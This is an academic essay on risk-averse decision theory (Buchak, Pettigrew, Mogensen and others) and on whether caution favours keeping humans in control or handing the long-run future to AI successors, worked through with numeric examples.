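
### Is caution a fair default?

The Risk Principle protects people from choices that are too risky for them, but it does nothing for people who would have wanted more risk. Buchak raises this objection and admits that she doesn't know why the asymmetry holds, but she defends it with an example. A carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work needs every passenger's permission to drive anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to travel unbelted.

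Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call the asymmetry unprincipled and think its only support is that it fits our reactions to particular cases. They offer two even-handed alternatives, which are to use the average of all reasonable attitudes to risk or to rank one option above another only when every reasonable attitude does.

The second alternative often gives no ranking. Suppose that reasonable attitudes run from √x to x²·⁶ and that human control carries no danger of vast suffering. In the two-lottery model, all of these attitudes favour AI succession if its danger is below 5.6%, and all favour human control if it is above 21%. Between those figures, reasonable people disagree, so the rule gives no ranking. That may accurately reflect their disagreement, but it doesn't help whoever has to decide.

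Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also explain the hikers differently. On their account, the leader should turn back because she has a duty not to impose a significant risk of harm on people who haven't consented to it, so she doesn't need to average anyone's attitude to risk. They support this with the example of a patient who agrees to a risky operation that is beneficial on average. Most people would let the surgeon go ahead without knowing the patient's attitude to risk, whereas Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid it because the patient might be cautious. Similarly, it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow the ticket only by restricting his principle to harms, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would rather appeal to harm directly. They claim only that the duty would explain these reactions better, not that it exists.

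The raffle ticket example is a good objection to Buchak, who doesn't limit her principle to harms. The operation is a weaker one, because a patient who understands the odds and agrees has told the surgeon a good deal about their attitude to this risk, and Buchak allows that consent might substitute for knowing someone's attitude.

A duty not to harm others without their consent doesn't clearly favor human or AI control, because future beings can't consent to either. Someone who distinguishes between imposing a risk and letting one continue might say that a handover to AI imposes the risk, while human control only leaves it in place. Someone who rejects that distinction has to go back to comparing the dangers of human and AI control.

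Their more basic doubt is whether to defer to other people's attitudes to risk at all. If an attitude to risk is just a person's strategy for pursuing their goals, and not part of what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone else should adopt it. Legal proxies and elected representatives are exceptions. A government deciding about AI succession represents its present voters, but future beings didn't elect it, and an AI company represents neither group.

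### Attitudes that depend on the choice

Even if we should defer to the risk attitudes of the people affected, our choice may determine who those people are. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that policies affecting who will exist also affect which attitudes to risk will exist.

In their case *Earlier or Later?*, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties who is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and who will grow up to want stability and so be cautious. Or you can wait until your settled thirties and have a different child, who is certain to have a merely satisfied life but will grow up to love risk. For illustration, suppose a very happy life is worth 100, a very unhappy one −100 and a satisfied one 10, and that the first child's risk function is x² and the second's is √x.

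| | Score by the cautious child's attitude | Score by the bold child's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier child: even chance of 100 or −100 | −50 | 41.4 |
| Later child: 10 for certain | 10 | 10 |

A principle that defers to the affected person's attitude to risk can't guide anyone, because whatever you do, it implies you should have done the other thing. If you have the earlier child, who is cautious, that child's attitude implies you should have waited, but if you wait, the later child is bold and their attitude implies you shouldn't have. The principle also implies that you did wrong by having a child whose life is sure to go well, merely because the child turns out to like taking risks.

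An obvious fix is to judge each option by the attitude to risk that would exist if you chose it. The earlier child then scores −50 and the later one 10, so this rule favors waiting. Philosophers have proposed the same solution for choices that change a person's own preferences, such as whether to become a writer whose standards will rise until she regrets her book.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the repair because of a second case, *City or Suburb?*. The child faces the same even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever you live. The suburb is slightly nicer, but children there grow up cautious, while city children grow up bold. Suppose the suburb adds 5 to each outcome. By each child's own attitude to risk, the suburban child's prospects score −45 and the city child's score 41.4. Under the repaired principle, you should therefore move to the city, where the child's life will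 be worse whether it goes well or badly. The principle also requires a different risk function for each option, which is irrational under risk-weighted expected utility theory.

Pettigrew's third clause doesn't resolve the difficulty. He can confidently say that we shouldn't take a risk if every possible population would be cautious enough to refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold, and note that the puzzles arise again if the populations are all cautious but to different degrees.

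### Successors made to like the gamble

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't discuss successors whose attitudes to risk come from training or design, so what follows is an inference from their argument. Such successors seem to be its most serious application. Parents have little control over how cautious a child will be, but developers might be able to choose an AI system's attitude to risk and copy it into every successor.

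Suppose the successors are conscious AIs with r(x) = √x, and the humans who would otherwise stay in charge have r(x) = x². AI succession again has a 10% chance of vast suffering, and human control has none. Under the humans' attitude to risk, human control scores 16.2 and succession scores 12.4. If we instead judge each option by the attitudes that would exist under it, human control still scores 16.2, but succession scores 69.5. Succession scores higher only because the developers have made successors who give the danger less weight, since the chances of vast suffering and of a great future are unchanged.

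The case of the city and the suburb also applies here. The developers could make every possible outcome of succession 50 units worse, which is half the distance from an empty future to a great one, and succession would still score 19.5. The principle is meant to protect future beings from other people's gambles, but it would then reward anyone who designed beings that accept the worst gambles.

Buchak's Risk Principle is open to the same abuse, because under it we use a person's attitude when we know it, and developers who had trained an attitude into a system might know it very well. Pettigrew's averaging has the further weakness that, if every member of the group counts, a developer could outweigh the cautious members by making more copies of a bold mind. Designers who wanted to prevent a handover could instead propose only extremely timid successors.

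Not every AI successor would raise this problem. A machine without experiences could have a risk function in the sense that it chooses between gambles in a regular way. But if it has no welfare, the gamble can't go badly for it, and there seems to be no reason to defer to its attitude. The humans living under its rule would still matter, and their attitudes to risk could also change as it educated and governed them.

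One way to block the manipulation is to use a single attitude for every option. It could be the average attitude of people alive now, which a choice about the far future can't alter. Buchak would object that we are neither authorised by future beings nor a fair sample of them. The single attitude could instead be Buchak's cautious default, applied even when we know the successors' attitudes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave room for such a default. But Buchak's reason for the default was ignorance of others' attitudes, and a developer who has chosen the successors' attitude knows what it is. The default would need a different justification, perhaps that a developer can't justify a gamble to tormented successors by citing a preference for risk that the developer gave them.

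## Is the risk to the world's total value or to each individual's life?

Every score so far comes from adding up the welfare in each possible future and then applying a risk function to the totals. Averaging people's attitudes to risk, as Pettigrew does for the hikers, changes the risk function but keeps that order. One can also reverse the order by first working out how good a gamble is for each being and then adding up the results.

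The usual order is impartial risk aversion, which treats the world's total value as the thing at risk. The reverse order is individual risk aversion, which treats each being's life as the thing at risk. If wᵢ is the welfare of the i-th of n beings, the two methods score an option like this:

- Impartial: REU(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)
- Individual: REU(w₁) + REU(w₂) + … + REU(wₙ)

Someone who maximises expected utility gets the same number whether they assess the risk to the world's total value or assess the risk to each individual's life and add up the results, as long as the same beings exist whatever happens and everyone agrees on the probabilities. With a curved risk function, the numbers can differ, and the two methods can recommend opposite choices.

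### Two people and one coin

Mogensen shows this with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function r(x) = x². You can leave each of them with 5 units of welfare, or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing.

| | Heads | Tails | Total welfare | Sum of the two REUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 5 each | 5 each | 10 for certain | 10 |
| Flip the coin | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 | 11 for certain | 5.5 |

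An even chance of 11 is worth r(0.5) × 11, or 2.75, to each of them, so the individual score for flipping is 5.5. The total is 11 whichever way the coin lands, so it carries no risk, and impartial risk aversion favours flipping however cautious the chooser is. Individual risk aversion favours not flipping for any risk function xᵏ with k above about 1.14.

Mogensen thinks that respect for other people's attitudes to risk supports the individual method. Buchak's Risk Principle covers only choices for one person, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply here. But she defends it by arguing that you should be able to justify a risk to the person who bears it, and both Afryea and Beom-seok would refuse the coin flip.

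In the published version of the paper, Mogensen compares ignoring their wishes with paternalism. On one account, I treat you paternalistically if I act for your sake without letting your will settle what I should do for you. Paternalists usually think they know better, but someone who replaces your attitude to risk with another while admitting that yours is just as reasonable doesn't have that excuse.

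### The clash with consequentialism

A total utilitarian can't accept the individual method, because in this case it rejects an option that is certain to produce more welfare. Anyone who rejects that option must care about something besides the total amount of welfare.

People who dislike inequality might reply that 11 and 0 is a worse outcome than 5 and 5, even though the total is higher. Mogensen therefore gives a second example, based on the Allais choices and on work by the philosopher Jacob Nebel. Afryea and Beom-seok are equally rich, get the same welfare from any sum of money, and again have r(x) = x². You choose between two lotteries on their behalf.

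| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery E | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million |
| Lottery F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

E and F produce the same two prizes on every ticket and differ at most in who gets which. If it doesn't matter which person is better off, E and F are equally good each time, whatever one thinks about inequality.

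Yet both people prefer F. Suppose welfare is the square root of the number of millions won, as in Mogensen's working paper. Lottery F then gives Afryea a certain welfare of 1, while E is worth 0.992 to her. For Beom-seok, F is worth 0.022 and E is worth 0.012. The individual method therefore ranks F above E, while the impartial method ranks them equally.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- A gamble is better overall if it has a higher REU for each person.
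- Two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare.
- Someone who cares only about outcomes shouldn't prefer one gamble to another that is at least as good whatever happens.

Given these assumptions, the individual method conflicts with every form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by welfare alone. Mogensen takes this to be a serious problem for Pettigrew, because Pettigrew addresses total utilitarians, who can't defer to individuals' attitudes in the way that respect seems to require. Mogensen suggests that respect for others' caution may push only people who reject consequentialism towards favouring extinction, if it pushes anyone.

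The objection doesn't affect Pettigrew's original argument, because a cautious donor who applies their own risk attitude to total value doesn't claim to defer to anyone.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew anticipated part of this problem. In the 2022 paper he describes Ann, who maximises expected utility, and Bob, who has the risk function r(x) = x¹·⁴. Option A gives Ann a coin flip for 12 or −8 and gives Bob 0. Option B gives Bob the coin flip and gives Ann 1. Ann prefers A because the flip has an expected utility of 2. Bob also prefers A because the flip has a risk-weighted expected utility of −0.42 for him. But B has the higher total utility whether the coin lands heads (13 against 12) or tails (−7 against −8).

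If Bob starts with the coin flip, he would gladly pass the risk to Ann, who is happy to take it, as in insurance. In this example the transfer destroys one unit of welfare, like an insurer's administrative fee. Both are still pleased with the deal, but under total utilitarianism only the lost unit counts.

Pettigrew says that this isn't a special fault of REU, because expected utility theory also recommends B when the aim is to maximise total welfare. He blames the difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk. He cites the philosopher Simon Blessenohl, who shows that such conflicts can arise whenever one person prefers an option and another doesn't, including when they disagree only about probabilities. But differences between people can't be the whole explanation, because Afryea and Beom-seok have the same risk function and agree about every probability. If both maximised expected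 utility, the conflict would disappear.

Pettigrew replied to Mogensen in *Utilitarianism and risk*, a 2023 post on the M-Phi blog. He distinguishes two objections. The first is that a consequentialist who wants to justify choices to people must value justification as well as welfare. The second is that the resulting theory violates the standard of justification that supported it.

He replies to the first by comparing attitudes to risk with beliefs. Suppose a gamble yields 5 in total if the London stock market's FTSE index rises and nothing if it doesn't, while the safe option yields 2. Asa and Bea are both rational and have the same evidence, but Asa thinks a rise is 50% likely and Bea thinks it is 25% likely. The gamble's expected value is 2.5 by Asa's probabilities and 1.25 by Bea's. Utilitarianism sets the aim but not whose probabilities to use. Someone could therefore choose probabilities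 that are justifiable to both Asa and Bea and still value only their welfare. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of attitudes to risk.

Pettigrew replies to the second that one has to justify the attitude to risk, not the choice. Suppose Asa and Bea can each have 2 for certain, or one of them can have 5 and the other nothing, depending on the index. Both are cautious and want the safe option, but the gamble gives a total of 5 instead of 4. If the chooser takes the gamble, Asa and Bea might complain that this went against what everyone wanted. Pettigrew would answer that the chooser faced a different decision problem, because Asa and Bea were each considering only their own welfare, while the chooser was considering the total.

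Mogensen isn't persuaded. If only the pursuit of good outcomes gives people moral reasons, and that pursuit doesn't favour any particular risk function, then a consequentialist has no moral reason to favour one. A duty to use the risk function of the people affected must come from an ideal of respect that is independent of good outcomes. Mogensen also thinks that any attractive ideal of this kind would require choosing lottery F. Someone who chose E could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that no option was better than E by their shared risk function, but F was equally good by that function and would have been by any other.

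Pettigrew's position seems consistent. A utilitarian who needs some risk function may use fairness to choose one, much as a judge may toss a coin between equal claims without thinking that coin tosses have value in themselves. But his answer to Asa and Bea shows how little they gain from having their attitudes to risk respected in this way. The chooser applies those attitudes to a question neither of them was asking, and in their case every possible attitude would have led to the same choice.

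### Which principle to give up

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a similar example to question whether we can learn anything about people's interests from their attitudes to risk. A policy-maker can choose between two policies. The first gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The second gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit and a 1% chance of the large one, and gives Bob a 2% chance of the small one. Risk-weighted expected utility allows both of them to prefer the first policy. With r(x) = x², they do so whenever the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times the small one. Yet the chances can be arranged so that, in every case, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who receives them.

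The example shows that at least one of these four claims is false:

- People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
- Those preferences can be cautious in the way that REU allows.
- A policy is better than another if it is in the best interest of everyone affected.
- Two policies are equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would give up the first. To defend the fourth, they ask whether the policy-maker could make a third person pay for the policy that Ann and Bob prefer. It is hard to see how one could justify this to that person, since the policy changes only who gets which benefit. If they are right, Bob can rationally dislike a gamble that is in his interest, which supports their doubt about deferring to other people's attitudes to risk.

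They mention another option, which is to give up the fourth claim and accept only that two policies are equally good if they give people the same set of individual prospects. Ann's and Bob's prospects differ between the policies, so this principle doesn't imply that the policies are equally good. It would suit someone who thinks fairness is about the chances people have.

Economists faced the same choice long before Buchak's theory. John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both maximise expected utility, and society always respects unanimous preferences, then social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. Equality of welfare adds nothing to such a sum. Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that anyone who wants to favour equality must therefore give up either rational social choice or respect for unanimous preferences. People who keep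 respect for unanimous preferences can apply their dislike of inequality to people's prospects, while those who keep rational social choice apply it to outcomes.

*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) describes Blessenohl's problem as a dilemma between acts that everyone disprefers and acts that are sure to turn out worse, and offers a way out based on people's complaints. In *Welfare and Autonomy under Risk*, Cibinel argues that people who care only about welfare end up overriding unanimous preferences even when everyone is rational and wants only their own welfare. But theories that give weight to autonomy have problems too. Some fail to respect the value of welfare in an important way, and the others give different people's welfare different priority in riskless choices just because their attitudes to risk differ.

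A middle position applies risk aversion to Harsanyi's question of which society you would choose if you had an equal chance of being each of its members. Someone with r(x) = x² would leave Afryea and Beom-seok alone, because an even chance of being the person with 11 or the person with 0 is worth 2.75, which is less than 5. They would also be indifferent between lotteries E and F, because both give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So this method avoids guaranteed inequality but still doesn't account for the shared preference for F.

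McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that utilitarianism of this general kind doesn't need any of the expected utility axioms. They prove two theorems, one for a fixed population and one for a population that can vary, in which a ranking of the prospects an individual might face determines the ranking of prospects for society. The social rankings give no weight to equality of chances or equality of results. They rank a coin toss that makes two people win or lose together equally with one that makes one person win and the other lose, if each person's own chance is the same in both.

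### People who may never exist

All these examples assume that Afryea, Beom-seok and the others exist whatever happens, but a choice about AI succession partly decides who will exist. Mogensen argues that the individual method then fails, because REU needs a utility for every outcome and a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they don't exist. The impartial method doesn't have this problem, because every future has a total value.

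The simplest of the three repairs he considers is to include only people who are certain to exist. He finds this reasonable, but it leaves out almost everyone in the long-run future, so respect for people's attitudes to risk would hardly matter to decisions about that future. In AI succession, this repair would cover people alive today and perhaps AI systems already running. Everyone else would fall under some other, more impersonal part of morality.

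Another repair gives non-existence a welfare of zero. Some philosophers defend this, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare. He compares it to saying that logic has a temperature.

Even if one accepts that never existing has a value of zero for a person, individual risk aversion has an extreme consequence that Mogensen doesn't discuss. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million chance of ever existing, and r(x) = x². The prospect of a happy life then counts for a millionth of its expected value, because squaring the chance multiplies it by another millionth. The prospect of a miserable life counts for about twice its expected value, because r gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

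Nearly every future human is in this position, since a child conceived a month later would be somebody else. Even if a happy future is almost certain, the chance that any given person will live in it is tiny. The sum over all possible people therefore gives happiness almost no weight and exaggerates misery. It would rank an empty future above almost any long human future with some chance of miserable lives. This is a much stronger conclusion than Pettigrew's, and it doesn't require a future full of suffering.

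The function r(x) = x/(5 − 4x) gives a milder result. When the chances are tiny, it multiplies expected happiness by about 1/5 and expected misery by about 5. A future would need more than 25 times as much expected happiness as expected misery to rank above an empty one.

AI systems might escape this effect for a reason unrelated to their welfare. Developers can store a trained system and run it in almost any future, so a particular AI mind could be nearly certain to exist. The individual method would then count that mind's happiness almost in full while ignoring the happiness of human descendants. That seems a good reason to reject combining individual risk aversion with a value of zero for non-existence.

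Mogensen's last repair calculates each person's REU on the assumption that their population exists. It then adds up these results to score each possible population, and applies REU again to the scores. He rejects it because of an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. The example has three equally likely states of the world, and everyone has r(x) = x². A dash means the person doesn't exist.

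| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba under gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

G and H differ only in that Csaba has a life worth living in state 3 under H. Under G, each state has a different population, so the method uses the totals 4, 10 and 10 and gives a score of 4 + r(2/3) × 6, or 6.67.

Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method groups them together. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, which is worth 0.25. The group scores 5.25 instead of something near 10, so H as a whole scores 4 + r(2/3) × 1.25, or 4.56. The method ranks H below G because an extra person has a life worth living.

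The mistake comes from treating a group of states as a single outcome. Expected utility theory allows this, but under REU the answer depends on how one groups the states. The impartial method uses the totals 4, 10 and 11 for H and gives it a value of 6.78, slightly more than G's.

Mogensen concludes that no known way of combining individuals' prospects both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable answers when it isn't. *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2021) similarly shows that, when it is uncertain who will exist and what they will prefer, no social ranking can meet minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for people's preferences about their own prospects. One way to avoid this problem is to drop the last requirement and judge people's final situations instead. Impartial risk aversion therefore has the practical advantage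 that one can at least calculate it for the long-run future.

### One fate or a million

The two methods also treat shared dangers differently. Suppose a million conscious successors will exist in any case. You can give each a life worth 0 for certain, or a 70% chance of a life worth 100 and a 30% chance of a life worth −100. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the same odds for their two planets, so with r(x) = x² the gamble again scores −2, this time for each successor. Individual risk aversion therefore favours the certain 0.

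The score for the world's total value depends on whether the successors' fates are independent. If they are, about 700,000 successors will live well and 300,000 badly, and the total is almost certain to be about 40 per successor. If one event decides all their fates, the total is either 100 or −100 per successor, and the impartial score is also −2. The next table covers cases where the successors are divided into equal groups whose fates are independent of each other.

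| Number of independent groups | Impartial REU per head | Individual REU per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 6.8 | −2 |
| 10 | 23.9 | −2 |
| 100 | 34.8 | −2 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.95 | −2 |

Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being any successor, would also give −2 in every row. Only impartial risk aversion gives a higher score when the risk is spread, and two independent fates are enough to make its score positive. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, civilisation on both planets scores −4 because the planets share one fate, but it would score 13.6 if their fates were independent.

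Defenders of the individual method could object that a total of 40 a head doesn't show the 300,000 miserable lives it includes. Those lives are certain to exist, and averaging doesn't make them better for the beings who live them. However, this objection is to offsetting one being's misery with another's happiness, and it would apply even if no risk were involved.

Copied AI minds are more likely than humans to fare well or badly together. Copies of a trained system start with the same values and the same capacity for pleasure and pain, if they have any. A flaw in training that left one copy in chronic distress would probably do the same to the others. Humans differ in temperament from birth, so a way of life that makes some miserable may suit others.

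Copies can still have different lives, because they do different work for different owners. To allow for this, let c be the chance that a common cause decides everyone's fate at once, and suppose that otherwise the successors' fates are independent. Each successor still has a 70% chance of a good life. The impartial score per head is then close to

40 − 84c + 42c²

At c = 10% the score is 32, and at 50% it is 8.5. It falls below zero only when c is above about 78%. So with these odds, a cautious person can accept a lot of shared danger, but probably not a civilisation made from copies of one untested mind.

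Pettigrew's four futures are the extreme case, because nearly everyone in a suffering-filled future suffers and nearly everyone in a great one flourishes. That fits a future under one permanent ruler, human or AI, but fits a future of many independent societies much less well. Human control has usually had the advantage of many governments, but a world oligarchy would remove it.

An impartially cautious person therefore has a reason to want several kinds of successor, built by different methods and living under different institutions. With ten independent groups, the chance that all of them fare badly is about six in a million. But the chance that at least one fares badly is 97%, and rival AI systems could harm one another's populations or threaten to. The table's figures, which assume independence, would then be wrong. Someone who cares only about each successor's prospects gets no benefit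 from variety and should instead work on raising each one's 70% chance of faring well.

### Wanting to make a difference

People can also be averse to the risk that their own action will achieve nothing or make things worse. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make it better oneself, and they regard the first as true benevolence. A person who combines the second desire with risk aversion can choose options that are worse for the world.

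Greaves and colleagues show that such a person violates stochastic dominance, the principle that you shouldn't reject an option that is at least as likely as another to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Suppose human control has an even chance of leading to a future worth 100 or 0, AI succession has an even chance of leading to one worth 101 or 0, and the outcomes are independent. Succession is then better for anyone who cares about how the future goes, whatever their attitude to risk.

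We can also score the handover by the difference it makes, with r(x) = x². There is a 25% chance that it replaces a good human future with nothing, a difference of −100. The other three outcomes, each also with a 25% chance, are no difference, a gain of 1, and a gain of 101. The score is −37.25, so a person afraid of doing harm would refuse the handover.

The same attitude would stop that person from preventing a handover. If AI succession is going to happen unless someone blocks it, blocking it might lose a future worth 101, and the score for blocking is −38.25. Caution about one's own effects therefore favours whatever will happen by default. Two equally cautious people could disagree about AI succession just because one thinks it is already under way.

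Greaves and colleagues also say that this combination leads to a strong form of collective defeat, in which a group whose members all follow their preferences makes the world worse. Suppose two donors can each fund a project, and a coin decides the results. Heads makes the first project worth 3 and the second −2, and tails does the reverse. With r(x) = x², each donor values the difference their own gift would make at −0.75, so both keep their money. If both had given, the world would have been 1 better whichever way the coin landed.

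The donor in Pettigrew's model faces a similar problem. The Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, so it will almost certainly change nothing. If it does change something, it is a hundred times as likely to have prevented a great future as a suffering-filled one. With r(x) = x¹·⁵ and Pettigrew's figures, the scores are:

| Option | Score by the world's total value, compared with the status quo | Score by the difference the donation makes |
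|---|---|---|
| Quiet End Foundation | +8.9 million | −1,517 million |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Happy Future Fund | −8.9 million | −15.1 million |

The donor who cares about making a difference keeps the money, and would choose the Happy Future Fund if forced to give. The ranking of the two charities reverses because the worst thing the Quiet End Foundation can do is prevent a great future, so the rule gives that outcome extra weight. When the donor considers the whole world, the rule instead gives extra weight to a future filled with suffering, which is then the worst outcome. The Happy Future Fund beats the status quo on the difference it makes only if k is below about 1.2.

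This may be part of why Pettigrew's conclusion strikes even generally cautious people as reckless. They imagine having caused the extinction that deprived the world of a great future. They might defend this reaction by appealing to a duty not to do harm, which limits how one may pursue good outcomes. But the reaction isn't evidence about which future is better, so a donor who wants only the best prospects for the world should set it aside.

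## Does the rule hold up as a guide to a single irreversible choice?

A handover to AI may happen only once, but other choices come before it, after it and alongside it. Several objections to REU concern such sequences of choices, and another is that its recommendations can depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Anyone who finds these objections decisive needs another theory of caution, and Pettigrew's conclusion about extinction may not follow from that theory.

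### Two cautious trips

Suppose that Pettigrew's birdwatcher, Sheila, is planning two trips. On the first she can see 49 new species for certain at Shapwick Heath or gamble on Leighton Moss, where the number depends on the migration. On the second she can again see 49 for certain, or gamble on a reserve where the migration has the opposite effect.

| | Migration has started | Migration hasn't started |
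|---|---|---|
| Leighton Moss (first trip) | 0 | 100 |
| The other reserve (second trip) | 100 | 0 |
| Both gambles | 100 | 100 |
| The safe reserve both times | 98 | 98 |

With r(x) = x², each gamble scores 25 on its own, so Sheila turns both down and sees 98 species. If she had taken both, she would have seen 100 however the migration went, because each gamble succeeds when the other fails.

A defender of the rule can reply that Sheila should consider the two trips together. If she knows about both from the start, she compares a certain 100 with a certain 98 and takes both gambles. She doesn't need to commit in advance, because she can predict that she will follow through. Once she has booked Leighton Moss, adding the second gamble guarantees her 100, while adding the safe trip gives her an even chance of 149 or 49, which scores 74.

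The reply works for a chooser who sees both decisions coming. Someone who maximises expected utility and values every species equally doesn't need that foresight, because each gamble is worth 50 to her, so she takes both. This advantage comes from risk neutrality, since an expected utility maximiser who valued each extra species a little less than the last could also turn down both gambles if they were offered one at a time. The problem is more serious when different people make the two choices. Governments and companies decide separately about AI systems, and if each avoids its own gamble, nobody may notice that the risks would have cancelled out.

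### Refusing free evidence

Foresight doesn't solve every problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that people who depart from expected utility will be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist over time. Defenders of other theories reply that their theory escapes the proof or that the result is acceptable. For example, a risk-avoidant person can have reason to refuse free evidence. Buchak grants this and thinks that refusing can be rational.

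Suppose human control would certainly lead to a future worth 75. AI succession would lead to one worth 100 if the successors are conscious and to an empty one if they aren't, and there is an 80% chance that they are. A free test is equally likely to raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 70%. Someone whose risk function is r(x) = x² will hand over control after the better result, because 0.9² × 100 is 81, but will keep humans in control after the worse one, because 0.7² × 100 is only 49.

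| Plan | REU if r(x) = x² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 64 | 80 |
| Keep human control without testing | 75 | 75 |
| Test, then choose | 72.8 | 82.5 |

Taking the test has the higher expected utility, but the cautious person would rather not have it. Before the test, human control gives them a certain 75. The test adds a 5% chance of an empty future, which lowers the value of their prospect by 7.3 units, and a 45% chance of a great one, which raises it by only 5.1 because a 45% chance gets a weight of about 0.2. After a good result, the great future has a 90% chance and a weight of 0.81, so they now think the handover is worth the risk.

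If they know they will do this, they will give up something to avoid the test. Suppose they must give up one unit to cancel it, which leaves them with 74. They could have taken the test, ignored the result and had 75 in every case. So a chooser who foresees everything can still pick an option that is worse whatever happens, and the reply that worked for Sheila doesn't work here.

The alternative is to make a plan and stick to it, which Wilkinson calls resolute choice in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*. He contrasts it with sophisticated choice, in which people predict what they will do later and choose their best option now given that prediction. Buchak has argued against combining her theory with sophisticated choice. A resolute person would take the test but decide beforehand what result is good enough. With an even chance of a favourable result, they would require it to raise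 the chance of conscious successors to about 93%. After seeing a favourable result, they would be satisfied with about 87%.

This complicates the advice to keep humans in charge so that they can learn more before handing over. People who remain in charge will go on learning and deciding, so they can't get the certain 75 unless they can bind their later choices. They can get 72.8, which is still better than the 64 from handing over now. The advice therefore still holds in this case, but they should also set the standard of evidence in advance and make it hard to relax. Better evidence would also help. If a favourable result raised the chance to 95% and an unfavourable one lowered it to 65%, testing would score 76.9, and the cautious person would prefer it to the certain 75.

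The advice can also fail. Suppose the chance of conscious successors is already 90%, and the test would move it to 95% or 85%. Handing over now scores 81. After an unfavourable result, succession would score 72.3, so humans would stay in control. Testing first therefore scores 76.9, and a cautious person would rather hand over at once than wait for free information. Someone who maximises expected utility would hand over after either result, so they wouldn't mind waiting.

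### One gamble or many?

Risk weighting may matter less when people face many gambles. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time, and that REU then recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility. She also argues that if REU's defenders loosen the assumptions about how people plan or frame their choices, they can no longer claim that the theory describes a steady attitude to risk.

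Wilkinson illustrates the argument with a donor who can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. With r(x) = x², the gamble scores 0.0101 and the safe donation scores 1. An option's score under this function is also the average result of the worse of two independent tries, because the chance that both tries reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. This interpretation helps show what happens when the choice comes up repeatedly.

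When somebody takes many independent gambles, the worse of two totals is typically about 0.56 standard deviations below the average. The average total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, but the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 donations, the gambles cure 10,100 people on average but score about 9,530, less than the 10,000 from the safe donations. The gambles score higher only after about 320,000 donations. Wilkinson puts the number at 11, which can't be right, because after 11 gambles there is still a 90% chance that nobody has been cured.

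Wilkinson's general result doesn't depend on that figure. He proves that, for any continuous risk function, enough repetitions will make REU prefer the option with the higher average. Enough other independent gambles later in life have the same effect. But he also shows that, for any number of later gambles, there are stakes high enough for REU and expected value to disagree, even with moderate caution. His examples of rare, momentous decisions include Harry Truman's about the atomic bomb and Norman Borlaug's about breeding new kinds of wheat. He argues that a theory that differs from its rival only in such cases is still a real alternative, because the right answer matters most there.

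AI succession seems to be a choice whose risk later gambles can't offset. Ten thousand later coin flips, each curing two people or nobody, give a total with a standard deviation of 100 people, which is negligible next to the 10¹⁹ life-years at stake in Pettigrew's model.

The choice about succession might still be one of a series of equally large gambles. AI successors could build successors of their own, and humans who stayed in charge would face a new risk of permanent tyranny each century. These gambles don't average out, though, because a bad enough result ends the series. If each handover, or each century, has a 1% chance of locking in vast suffering, the chance that it has happened reaches one half after 69 of them. Later successes can make up for the donor's earlier failures, but not for a future that nobody can leave. The long-run argument would apply if many regions or planets made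 separate choices whose results added up, but then succession wouldn't be a single irreversible choice.

### Value elsewhere in the universe

According to the encyclopedia, an outcome must, strictly speaking, describe the entire world in which the chooser lives. Someone who cares about the total value of the universe must therefore count any civilisations in other galaxies, even though neither human control nor AI succession on Earth would affect most of them.

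Events elsewhere that are independent of the choice don't change how expected utility ranks the options, but they may change how REU ranks them. Wilkinson, citing Christian Tarsney and his own work, mentions a general result that as independent background uncertainty grows, the option with the higher average eventually becomes at least as likely as the other to reach every level of total value. Any plausible theory of risk must then rank that option higher.

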